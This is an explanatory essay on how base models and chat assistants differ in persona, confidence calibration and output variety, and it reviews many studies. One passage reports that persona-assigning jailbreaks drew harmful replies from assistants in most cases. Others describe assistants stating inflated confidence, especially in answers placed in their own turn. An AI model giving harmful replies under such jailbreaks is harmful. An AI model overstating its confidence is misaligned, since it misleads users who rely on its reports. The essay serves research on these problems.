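Suppose a researcher writes 20 documents that all break off at "I would describe myself as". One is a sailor's dating profile, another a letter from a young nun, and another an interview with a chatbot. The researcher gives them to a base model and to the chat assistant trained from it, testing the assistant both with and without the chat template. With the template, the user's message contains the document and then asks the assistant to describe itself. Any predictions about the outcome are based on the evidence above, not on results from this experiment.

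| Document | Base model | Assistant without the template | Assistant asked in a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor's profile | An easy-going man who loves the sea | Much the same, perhaps more agreeable | An AI |
| Nun's letter | A devout woman with some doubts | Much the same, perhaps more agreeable | An AI |
| Chatbot interview | An AI, possibly called ChatGPT | An AI, probably under its own name | An AI, under its own name |

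If only one of the 20 documents has an AI as its speaker, the base model should describe an AI about once, while the assistant in a chat should do so nearly every time. Without its template, the assistant should behave much more like the base model. If the user asks the assistant to continue the sailor's profile, it should write as the sailor, because that is a writing task, and identify itself as an AI again when the user next asks who it is.

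Drawing ten completions of each document would show which details change from sample to sample. The profile establishes that its author is a sailor but may not give his age, so the base model may make him 35 in one sample and 60 in the next, just as the object can change between samples in twenty questions. The assistant's wording will vary too, but it should name the same developer each time.

If the base model writes "I would describe myself as lonely, and afraid of being switched off" in the chatbot interview, a researcher who saw only that document could easily mistake the line for a confession. In the other 19 documents, the same model also describes itself as a sailor and a nun. The line about loneliness is a reasonable prediction of what an AI says in an interview, given how many stories have been written about lonely machines.

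Averaging completions doesn't produce a single personality either. If 200 completions describe an outgoing speaker and 200 a shy one, the average is a moderately sociable person who appears in none of them. Base models do have measurable tendencies when the prompt contains little context, as the completions of "My job is to" showed. It can be sound to conclude that most speakers a model invents are friendly, but calling the model itself friendly treats many different speakers as one.

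An assistant's persona is harder to change with a prompt than people used to base models tend to expect. The three assistants that Lu and colleagues tested generally took on the jobs they were given but still described themselves as AI. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. It claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, only after the researchers steered it away from the Assistant persona.

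Prompts designed for the purpose can do much more than this. Jailbreaks that assigned a persona likely to comply got harmful replies from the same three models in 65 to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kind of question on its own. An assistant can therefore keep its name in one role but give harmful replies in another. A researcher who assigns a role and gets answers in the right voice would need to test separately whether the assistant's refusals or preferences also changed.

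## Where can a model's confidence be read, and is it right?

When a chat assistant writes that it is 90% sure, users take the figure as its estimate of its own chance of being right. A base model that writes "I'm 90% sure" is only predicting that the person in the text would say so. A model's confidence also shows in the probabilities it assigns and in how often its answers to the same question agree. By those measures, base models' confidence usually matches their accuracy more closely than assistants' does.

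### Three ways to read confidence

Likelihood-based confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer. For the capital of Australia, a model might assign 72% to "Canberra" and 20% to "Sydney". Reading these values requires access to token probabilities, which some chat products don't provide. This measure works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text, the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

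Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase, such as "fairly high", that a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Anyone can get it from any chat product.

A researcher can measure sample agreement by asking the same question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouping the answers by meaning and counting them. If 36 of the 50 answers are Canberra, the confidence in that answer is 72%. This method works with free text and doesn't require token probabilities, but the model has to generate 50 answers to every question.

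With single-token answers, agreement between samples approaches the answer's likelihood as the number of samples grows. Verbalised confidence has no such link to the likelihood. The model generates the figure as text after the answer, so it can give "Canberra" a probability of 72% and still write "99%". The P(True) method combines asking with token probabilities. The researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the word "true".

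Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, so researchers should state which one they tested.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

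ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Here is an invented case with 100 answers, all of which fall into three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 2 |
| 70–80% | 20 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0 |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 6 |

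The ECE is 8%. The model's average confidence over all 100 answers is 75% and its accuracy is 71%. This gap is only 4 points because underconfidence in one bin partly offsets overconfidence in another. The ECE is always at least as large as this overall gap.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, if it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the AUROC is 50%. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins and which answers they score, so values from different studies are hard to compare.

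### Why predicting text favours calibration

Suppose that, across many questions, a base model gives its favourite answer 70%, but that answer follows in only 60% of the documents. To keep the sum simple, treat all other answers as one. Pretraining's logarithmic penalty then averages

−0.6 × ln(0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.3) = 0.696

The penalty would be lowest, at 0.673, if the model gave its top choice a probability of 60%, matching the actual frequency. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence towards that frequency.

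*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment to its confidence, such as lowering it slightly whenever it is 70%, would reduce the model's penalty. It is plausible, but only assumed, that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

A base model's probability for an answer should match how often that answer appears in text, and text isn't always true. If 80% of the documents that answer a question repeat a myth, the model should give the myth 80%. That probability is well calibrated to what documents say, but not to whether the myth is true. On exam questions and trivia, most written answers are correct, so an answer's frequency in text should be close to its chance of being right.

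SFT uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it needn't harm calibration much, but training on rewards can harm it more. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which is right for a given question. Choosing A 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while always choosing A earns 0.60. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 100%, which is 40 percentage points above A's actual accuracy.

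The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. The best balance between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(average reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A starts at 60%, it ends at 92% when β is 0.1 and at 65% when β is 1. The damage to calibration should therefore vary a lot between developers' training recipes.

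*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same general argument about reinforcement learning and extends it to DPO, because nothing in DPO ties an answer's probability to how often that answer is right.

Verbalised confidence could also become unreliable more directly, if raters or reward models score answers higher for sounding sure. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct.

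### Nine comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced P(True), reported that language models could judge the validity of their own claims fairly well. OpenAI (2023) reported that RLHF had damaged GPT-4's calibration. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities, so asking the model for its confidence became the standard advice.

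Developers have published little about calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports and model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. They call this an illustration rather than a full survey.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured both likelihood-based and verbalised confidence in three matched pairs. The multiple-choice questions came from ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. They then showed the model the question with that answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was correct. The table gives the ECE in per cent.

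| Questions | Model | Likelihood: base | Likelihood: chat | Stated: base | Stated: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.9 | 11.3 | 35.3 | 22.8 |
| ARC-Easy | Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 8.5 | 33.0 | 8.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 21.3 | 40.8 | 29.8 |
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | 1.2 | 22.3 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 23.7 |
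| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 12.7 | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 5.1 | 15.2 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 15.9 |

The likelihoods were worse calibrated after post-training in all nine comparisons. The clearest case is Mistral on MMLU, where accuracy barely moved (59.6% before, 59.7% after) but the ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.3% because the model assigned much higher probabilities to its answers. On ARC-Easy, the ECE rose by only 0.5 to 4.4 points.

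Verbalised confidence improved in six of the nine cases, but Llama on MMLU, one of the three exceptions, is a reason to doubt that users can rely on the confidence an assistant states. The base model stated 48.2% confidence on average and was right 64.1% of the time, so it was underconfident by about 16 points. The chat version was overconfident by about 23 points, stating 91.8% on average and getting 68.4% right. For both models the ECE is hardly larger than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which means that nearly all of the error comes from confidence being consistently too low in the base model and too high in the chat version.

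The averages for Llama's other question sets show what probably happened:

| Questions | Base: stated | Base: right | Chat: stated | Chat: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 49.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 82.2% |
| MMLU | 48.2% | 64.1% | 91.8% | 68.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.8% | 70.8% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

The base model's average stated confidence stays close to 48% and the chat version's close to 91%, however hard the questions are. Post-training seems to have replaced one default figure with another. On ARC-Easy, 91% is closer to actual accuracy than 48%, so the ECE falls, and on MMLU it is further away, so the ECE rises. Stated confidence could still vary usefully between questions within a set, which averages can't show. But Qwen's averages are no more encouraging, since both versions' average stated confidence was lowest on CommonsenseQA, where both were most accurate.

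A base model's poor figures here are unsurprising, because the prompt asked for a number and gave no examples. The model had to predict which number would come next in such a document, and very few documents contain the success rate of the model completing them. Worked examples might help. According to Xie and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on P(True) improved considerably with more examples.

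The table also casts doubt on the standard advice. In the chat versions, stated confidence was never better calibrated than likelihood, and tied with it only for Llama on ARC-Easy. These are small open models from 2024, so the advice of Tian and colleagues may still hold for other assistants, but a researcher who can get token probabilities shouldn't assume that it does.

### The chat template and the model's own answers

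The chat template could cause some of this, since assistants often open with "Certainly" or "Sure" and the probabilities of their first tokens may reflect that habit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the template from that of post-training in six matched pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, the average likelihood ECE was 6.2% for the base models, 19.3% for the assistants in plain text and 22.0% for the assistants in their template. So most of the error comes from post-training, and the template adds a little. The error varied widely between models, rising from 5.7% to 10.9% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2% to 42.1% in Gemma 3 4B.

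Both Qwen3 base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 4%, although Qwen's pretraining data includes a lot of instructions and model-written answers. This fits the argument about penalties. A model can learn from assistant-style text by predicting it and still keep its likelihoods calibrated.

Post-training can appear to improve or worsen the calibration of a model's stated confidence, depending on which answers the researcher asks about. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it worsened in all six pairs, with the average ECE rising from 39% to 61% when the models gave a percentage. This seems to contradict Proskurina and colleagues, but they asked only about the option the model had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question in turn, three of which are wrong. Suppose a base model states 48% for everything and its chat version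 states 91%. Scoring all four options, of which 25% are correct, gives an ECE of 23% for the base model and 66% for the chat version. Scoring only the chosen answers, if 80% of them are right, gives 32% and 11%.

The models' confidence figures for the four options also didn't total 100%, as they should when only one option can be correct. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, it was between 135% and 243%.

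Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference an ownership bias. Moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn raised confidence by 16 points on average with P(True), by 18 when the model gave a percentage, and by 27 when it chose from a scale between "very low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. The bias also appeared on maths problems and on questions without listed options.

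This result fits the earlier finding that OLMo 2's chat version nearly always adopted a wrong answer that researchers had inserted as its own previous reply, although assistants' tendency to agree with users might have suggested the reverse. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers likewise wrote each option into the assistant's turn, so most of the model's "own" answers were ones it wouldn't have picked. Placing the text in the assistant's turn seems to be enough to produce the effect. In ordinary writing, people who have just given an answer seldom say that it is probably wrong, so the model may be predicting how someone in that position would talk. The question's wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", which could account for part of the effect.

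The researchers recommend pasting a model's answer into a new user message before asking how confident it is. In their tests this reduced the ECE by up to 26 points on average. The method takes little effort and is worth trying, but these models were already overconfident, so anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced the ECE. Right and wrong answers generally had similar spreads of confidence, so the method may do little to help a user tell them apart.

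### Agreement between samples

Most questions that people ask have no lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues extended calibration to free-text answers. They gave each model a question after five worked examples, drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, and grouped the answers that had the same meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level. For example, it should be right on 70% of the questions where the largest group holds 70% of the answers.

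More than 650 tests on trivia and maths questions covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got far fewer questions right. The base models' calibration is surprising because nothing in pretraining requires a model to track how often it will give answers with a particular meaning.

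Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by arguing that a model can lower the total probability of "Paris" answers only if it can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. It needs this prediction because it has to start adjusting at the first token, whether the answer will begin with "Paris" or with "The capital". Predicting this distribution should be easy for a simple factual question.

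Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the DPO version, as one would expect from the argument about penalties.

Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition even in a base model, because the model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on maths. On a typical school problem, perhaps 30 of the 50 samples would reach the same result and the rest would give various wrong answers. The agreement would then be only 60%, although the most common result is almost always right. Assistants that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-level ones.

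The researchers tested their explanation by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of final answers directly from the question. Where the add-on predicted this spread well, the model was usually well calibrated. The test covers a single model family and one set of school maths problems, and only part of the theory has a full proof. But the explanation accounts for the results on direct answers, DPO and reasoning together, which most work on calibration does not attempt.

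Agreement between repeated answers can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones if a model gives the same answer every time. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers from Qwen3 14B to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The base model's answers formed 9.26 clusters per question on average, and the chat version's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the chat version.

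However, these clusters measure differences in wording. Two answers share a cluster if their sets of adjacent letter pairs overlap by at least 40%, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would fall into different clusters. Answers in different clusters can therefore have the same meaning, including those in the base model's 9.26 clusters. Liu also cut answers off at 40 tokens. With a limit of 200, the chat version produced 8.30 clusters on a smaller set of 50 questions. Even with the 40-token limit, chat versions from other families lost much less variety, with 7.27 clusters for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.87 for Mistral 7B.

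The wording measure can also miss answers that repeat each other in different words. It put the chat version's ten answers into one cluster on 40% of all 790 questions in the set, while a measure closer to meaning did so on 79%. Ten matching answers from an assistant are thus weaker evidence than ten matching answers from a base model. The earlier experiment with Llama 2 found that rewording the question between samples helps. Liu suggests using the uncertainty in each token's probabilities instead, but that measure's AUROC was only 60% on the questions with a single cluster.

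### Training that restores calibration

If text prediction tends to produce calibrated likelihoods and rewards distort them, more text prediction should repair some of the damage. Xie and colleagues used SFT to train the post-trained Qwen3 4B on examples from seven tasks, including judging whether an answer was correct. The average ECE fell from 16.3% to 3.4% and the AUROC rose from 81% to 88%. Training on the same data with DPO or reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable. To preserve the model's abilities, the researchers used correct solutions it had written itself. When they instead used the solutions supplied with a set of school maths problems, accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

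A system can use such confidence to decide when to look something up. On trivia questions, searching only when the model was unsure gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches. But the training examples came from the same seven tasks as the tests, so the repair may not extend to other subjects.

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. Ordinary training for correctness gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer and changed the reward:

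reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 90% now scores −0.81, and one with 10% scores −0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The expected score is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. That highest score is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

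Some other penalties for bad confidence lack this property. With the logarithmic penalty from pretraining, a model would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0, than by giving an answer with a 50% chance of being right, which would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The results, in per cent, include the average expected calibration error (ECE) on six other question sets.

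| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7 | 54 | 53 | 40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0 | 50 | 37 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 69 | 3 | 21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 37%. A model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would also have an ECE of 37%. The trained model's AUROC of 50% is consistent with this, since it means that its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) reduced the ECE to 3% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On maths, the ECE was 10% with calibration rewards and 26% without.

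RLCR trains the confidence that a model states and doesn't aim to correct its likelihoods. It also needs questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people ask assistants. On the other question sets, the trained model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, about half the base model's error.

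## Why do assistants repeat themselves, and are base models really more varied?

An assistant shows mode collapse when it keeps giving the same few answers to a request that many answers would satisfy, such as a request for a joke, a metaphor or a random number. Repeating an answer to a factual question isn't necessarily mode collapse, since the model may simply have learned the answer. Most researchers attribute mode collapse to post-training. At first they blamed RLHF in particular, partly because of a mistake about how OpenAI had trained one model.

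### The model that picked 97

In 2022 janus, who had proposed calling language models simulators, described odd repetition in text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model in OpenAI's API. When a prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is", the model put much of its probability on 97. Other prompts also led it to repeat particular outcomes. janus attributed this to RLHF, because almost everyone assumed that OpenAI had trained the model that way.

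OpenAI had actually trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning. The training examples were answers written by people, plus model-written answers that raters had given 7 out of 7. janus published a correction, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. Jan Leike said that a mix of previously trained models had produced the rated answers, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by training on their answers.

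A reply to janus then reported tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model didn't settle on 97. On four prompts, the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models, and on a fifth they were the least varied of the three. The reply argued that RLHF doesn't cause more collapse than SFT, because RLHF includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model and SFT normally doesn't. Five prompts are thin evidence, though, and a note in the reply acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published soon after, showed that RLHF made a model's probabilities more concentrated.

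Looking at one token at a time can also miss repetition. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a model trained too hard towards positive sentiment ended its stories at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The events leading up to the wedding could vary a lot, so the choice of each next word might have looked normal. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in tokens and variety in ideas differently, so a finding about tokens may not hold for ideas.

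### Counting the plausible next tokens

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is:

entropy = −(sum over tokens of p × ln p)

where p is each token's probability. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert it into a number that is easier to picture:

branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

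The branching factor is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy as the model's forecast. In the invented forecast for "I'm feeling overwhelmed with", the four tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%. The entropy is 1.14, which gives a branching factor of 3.1. If one token had 97% and the others 1% each, the branching factor would be 1.2.

Small differences in branching factor compound because it applies at every token. Over ten tokens, a branching factor of 2.4 is equivalent to about 6,300 equally likely texts, and a factor of 1.2 to about six.

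Yang, Li and Holtzman drew 50 outputs per prompt from matched pairs in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories. The branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the chat versions, and at the start of the reply it could be as much as ten times lower (1.2 rather than 12). Part of that initial difference may come from formatting rather than ideas, because only the chat versions received a template showing that a reply came next.

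The lower branching factor explains why raising the temperature often has little effect on an assistant. On science and maths questions, the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding unlikely tokens. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5% in the Llama 3 70B base model but only from 78.5 to 75.9% in its chat version. They describe the change in assistants as typically under 10%, but the chat version of the smaller model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 63.0 to 50.5%. It lost a fifth of its accuracy, compared with nearly a third for its base model.

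The branching factor also tended to fall as a text grew longer, in base models as well as assistants. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model went on writing. So a model becomes more predictable simply by continuing its own text, and post-training makes the branching factor much lower from the start.

### Random numbers, games and poems

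Some tasks call for unpredictable answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's own assistants and with Tülu 3 at several stages of post-training. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. All the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and by the researchers' measure most were at least ten times as far from an even spread as the base model. But 7 was the base model's most common number too. Post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, which fits the experiment with 100 openings, where later training stages made the base model's most common openings even more common.

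The assistants did better when asked for ten numbers at once, but mostly because they avoided repeating themselves. A random sequence of ten numbers from this range most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models also produced sequences with three repeats most often, while every assistant most often produced sequences with none. People make the same mistake of using too few repeats when they try to look random.

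West and Potts also had the models play rock, paper, scissors and a version of hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock, paper, scissors: 8B | Rock, paper, scissors: 70B | Hide-and-seek: 8B | Hide-and-seek: 70B |
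|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, though they were still well short of random. In hide-and-seek, SFT lowered the score by 52 points in the small model and 45 in the large one, more than DPO did. In rock, paper, scissors, DPO had the larger effect, lowering the score by 10 and 13 points, compared with 4 and 6 for SFT. The assistants were also more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

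In a test of creative writing, people compared pairs of four-line poems by the 70B base model and two assistants, on four everyday subjects. A poem by the base model won on originality for all four subjects, including one about coffee that ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" The base model's poems never won on pleasantness, and only one won when people chose the poem they preferred. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

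Four contests with five poems per model are a small test. Original poems also aren't necessarily varied, since a poet could write the same strange poem over and over. Still, the result suggests what might happen when developers train a model on people's preferences.

### Different assistants, similar answers

Repetition matters more if assistants from different companies also repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

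In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river.

Two answers can have a similarity score of 0.8 without sharing the same idea. For reference, Jiang and colleagues scored random pairs of answers to different requests, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. But two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, even if they share no ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between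 20 and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains, but the raw scores exaggerate it. Neither team compared the models with people given the same requests, so nobody knows how much of the similarity is unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Other comparisons turned up regularly, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, often in answers that offered several metaphors. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, so this example makes repetition look worse than it usually is.

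These studies measure how similar assistants are to each other but don't compare them with their base models, so they can't show which stage of training causes the similarity. They do make it less likely that the habits come from one company's choices. The models could have learned from the same human writing or from each other's answers, or the raters at different companies could have similar tastes.

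### Do raters prefer the usual answer?

In preference optimisation, a rater compares two answers to one request, so they can't tell whether the model gives everyone else the same answer. If most people find 7 a slightly more convincing random number than 4, the model scores best by answering 7 every time.

Raters may also favour familiar text simply because it is familiar, which Zhang and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias. As Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) summarise it in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tended to choose answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove this bias, because a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

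Preference optimisation ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability p by e^(reward / β), as in the calibration example. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α × ln p for being typical. Then

new probability is proportional to p × e^(α × ln p / β) = p^(1 + α/β)

The bias therefore has the same effect as a lower temperature. If α equals β, the effect is the same as a temperature of 0.5, and the branching factor in the earlier example would drop from 3.1 to 2.2. With no bonus, α is zero and equally good answers keep their original shares.

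This is a plausible account of why post-training exaggerates preferences such as the one for 7. It assumes that the starting model and the base model rank answers the same way, which is only roughly true after SFT. It also can't explain any narrowing that happens before preference optimisation.

Changing the prompt seems to recover some of the lost variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method from Zhang and colleagues called verbalised sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each and then draws one from the list. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. As the number sequences showed, assistants avoid repeating themselves within one reply, and this tendency, otherwise a drawback, is useful when the user asks for a list.

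### Planting a metaphor

If preference optimisation caused most of the repetition, a model that had only been through SFT should give fairly varied answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by drawing 50 answers to each of the 100 requests from Jiang and colleagues at every stage of post-training. The table gives the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request.

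| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT. The requests that produced the most uniform answers at that point were largely the same as those at the end of training.

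The conclusion is safer for Olmo 3 than for Tülu 3. On requests from the same collection, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas. Both Tülu models were close to that level after SFT, and DPO then raised the similarity of their answers by about 0.09. The table has no column for the base models, which would have needed different prompts, so we can't tell from it how much similarity SFT added.

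To find out what SFT itself does, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they later tested (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used the comparisons they wanted to count. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic from the trained model. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, each topic's most common comparison appeared in 39% of samples, although the model had learned only the format from the training data.

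They then added one more metaphor per topic and trained again from the start. When the added example used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92% of samples. When it used the sixth most common one, such as time as a thief, that comparison reached only 1 to 12%. They also tried food comparisons, which the model had never made. After training on examples including one that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model never called time a sandwich and still called it a river in 48% of samples.

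This is surprising because the test prompt was identical to the instruction in the training example. Apparently, the model still tended to produce the river metaphor after about 14 passes through the training set, which included the sandwich metaphor. Training all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on gave the same result for every food metaphor.

The model did learn the sandwich example once the training set contained five to seven copies of it. So the researchers' claim that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. SFT can introduce a new favourite, but that takes more examples than strengthening an old one. Five copies are about half a per cent of this small training set. Commercial sets can have millions of examples, and the experiment doesn't show whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters.

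### "Sure! Happy to help."

Fortier and colleagues also looked for the same common comparisons in base models without any fine-tuning. They gave three base models the line "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" to complete. The results were fairly varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same line, Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of samples. The table shows the most common comparison for each topic with this opening, next to the most common one from the Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the format.

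| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% | River |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% | Photograph |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% | Shadow |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% | Map |
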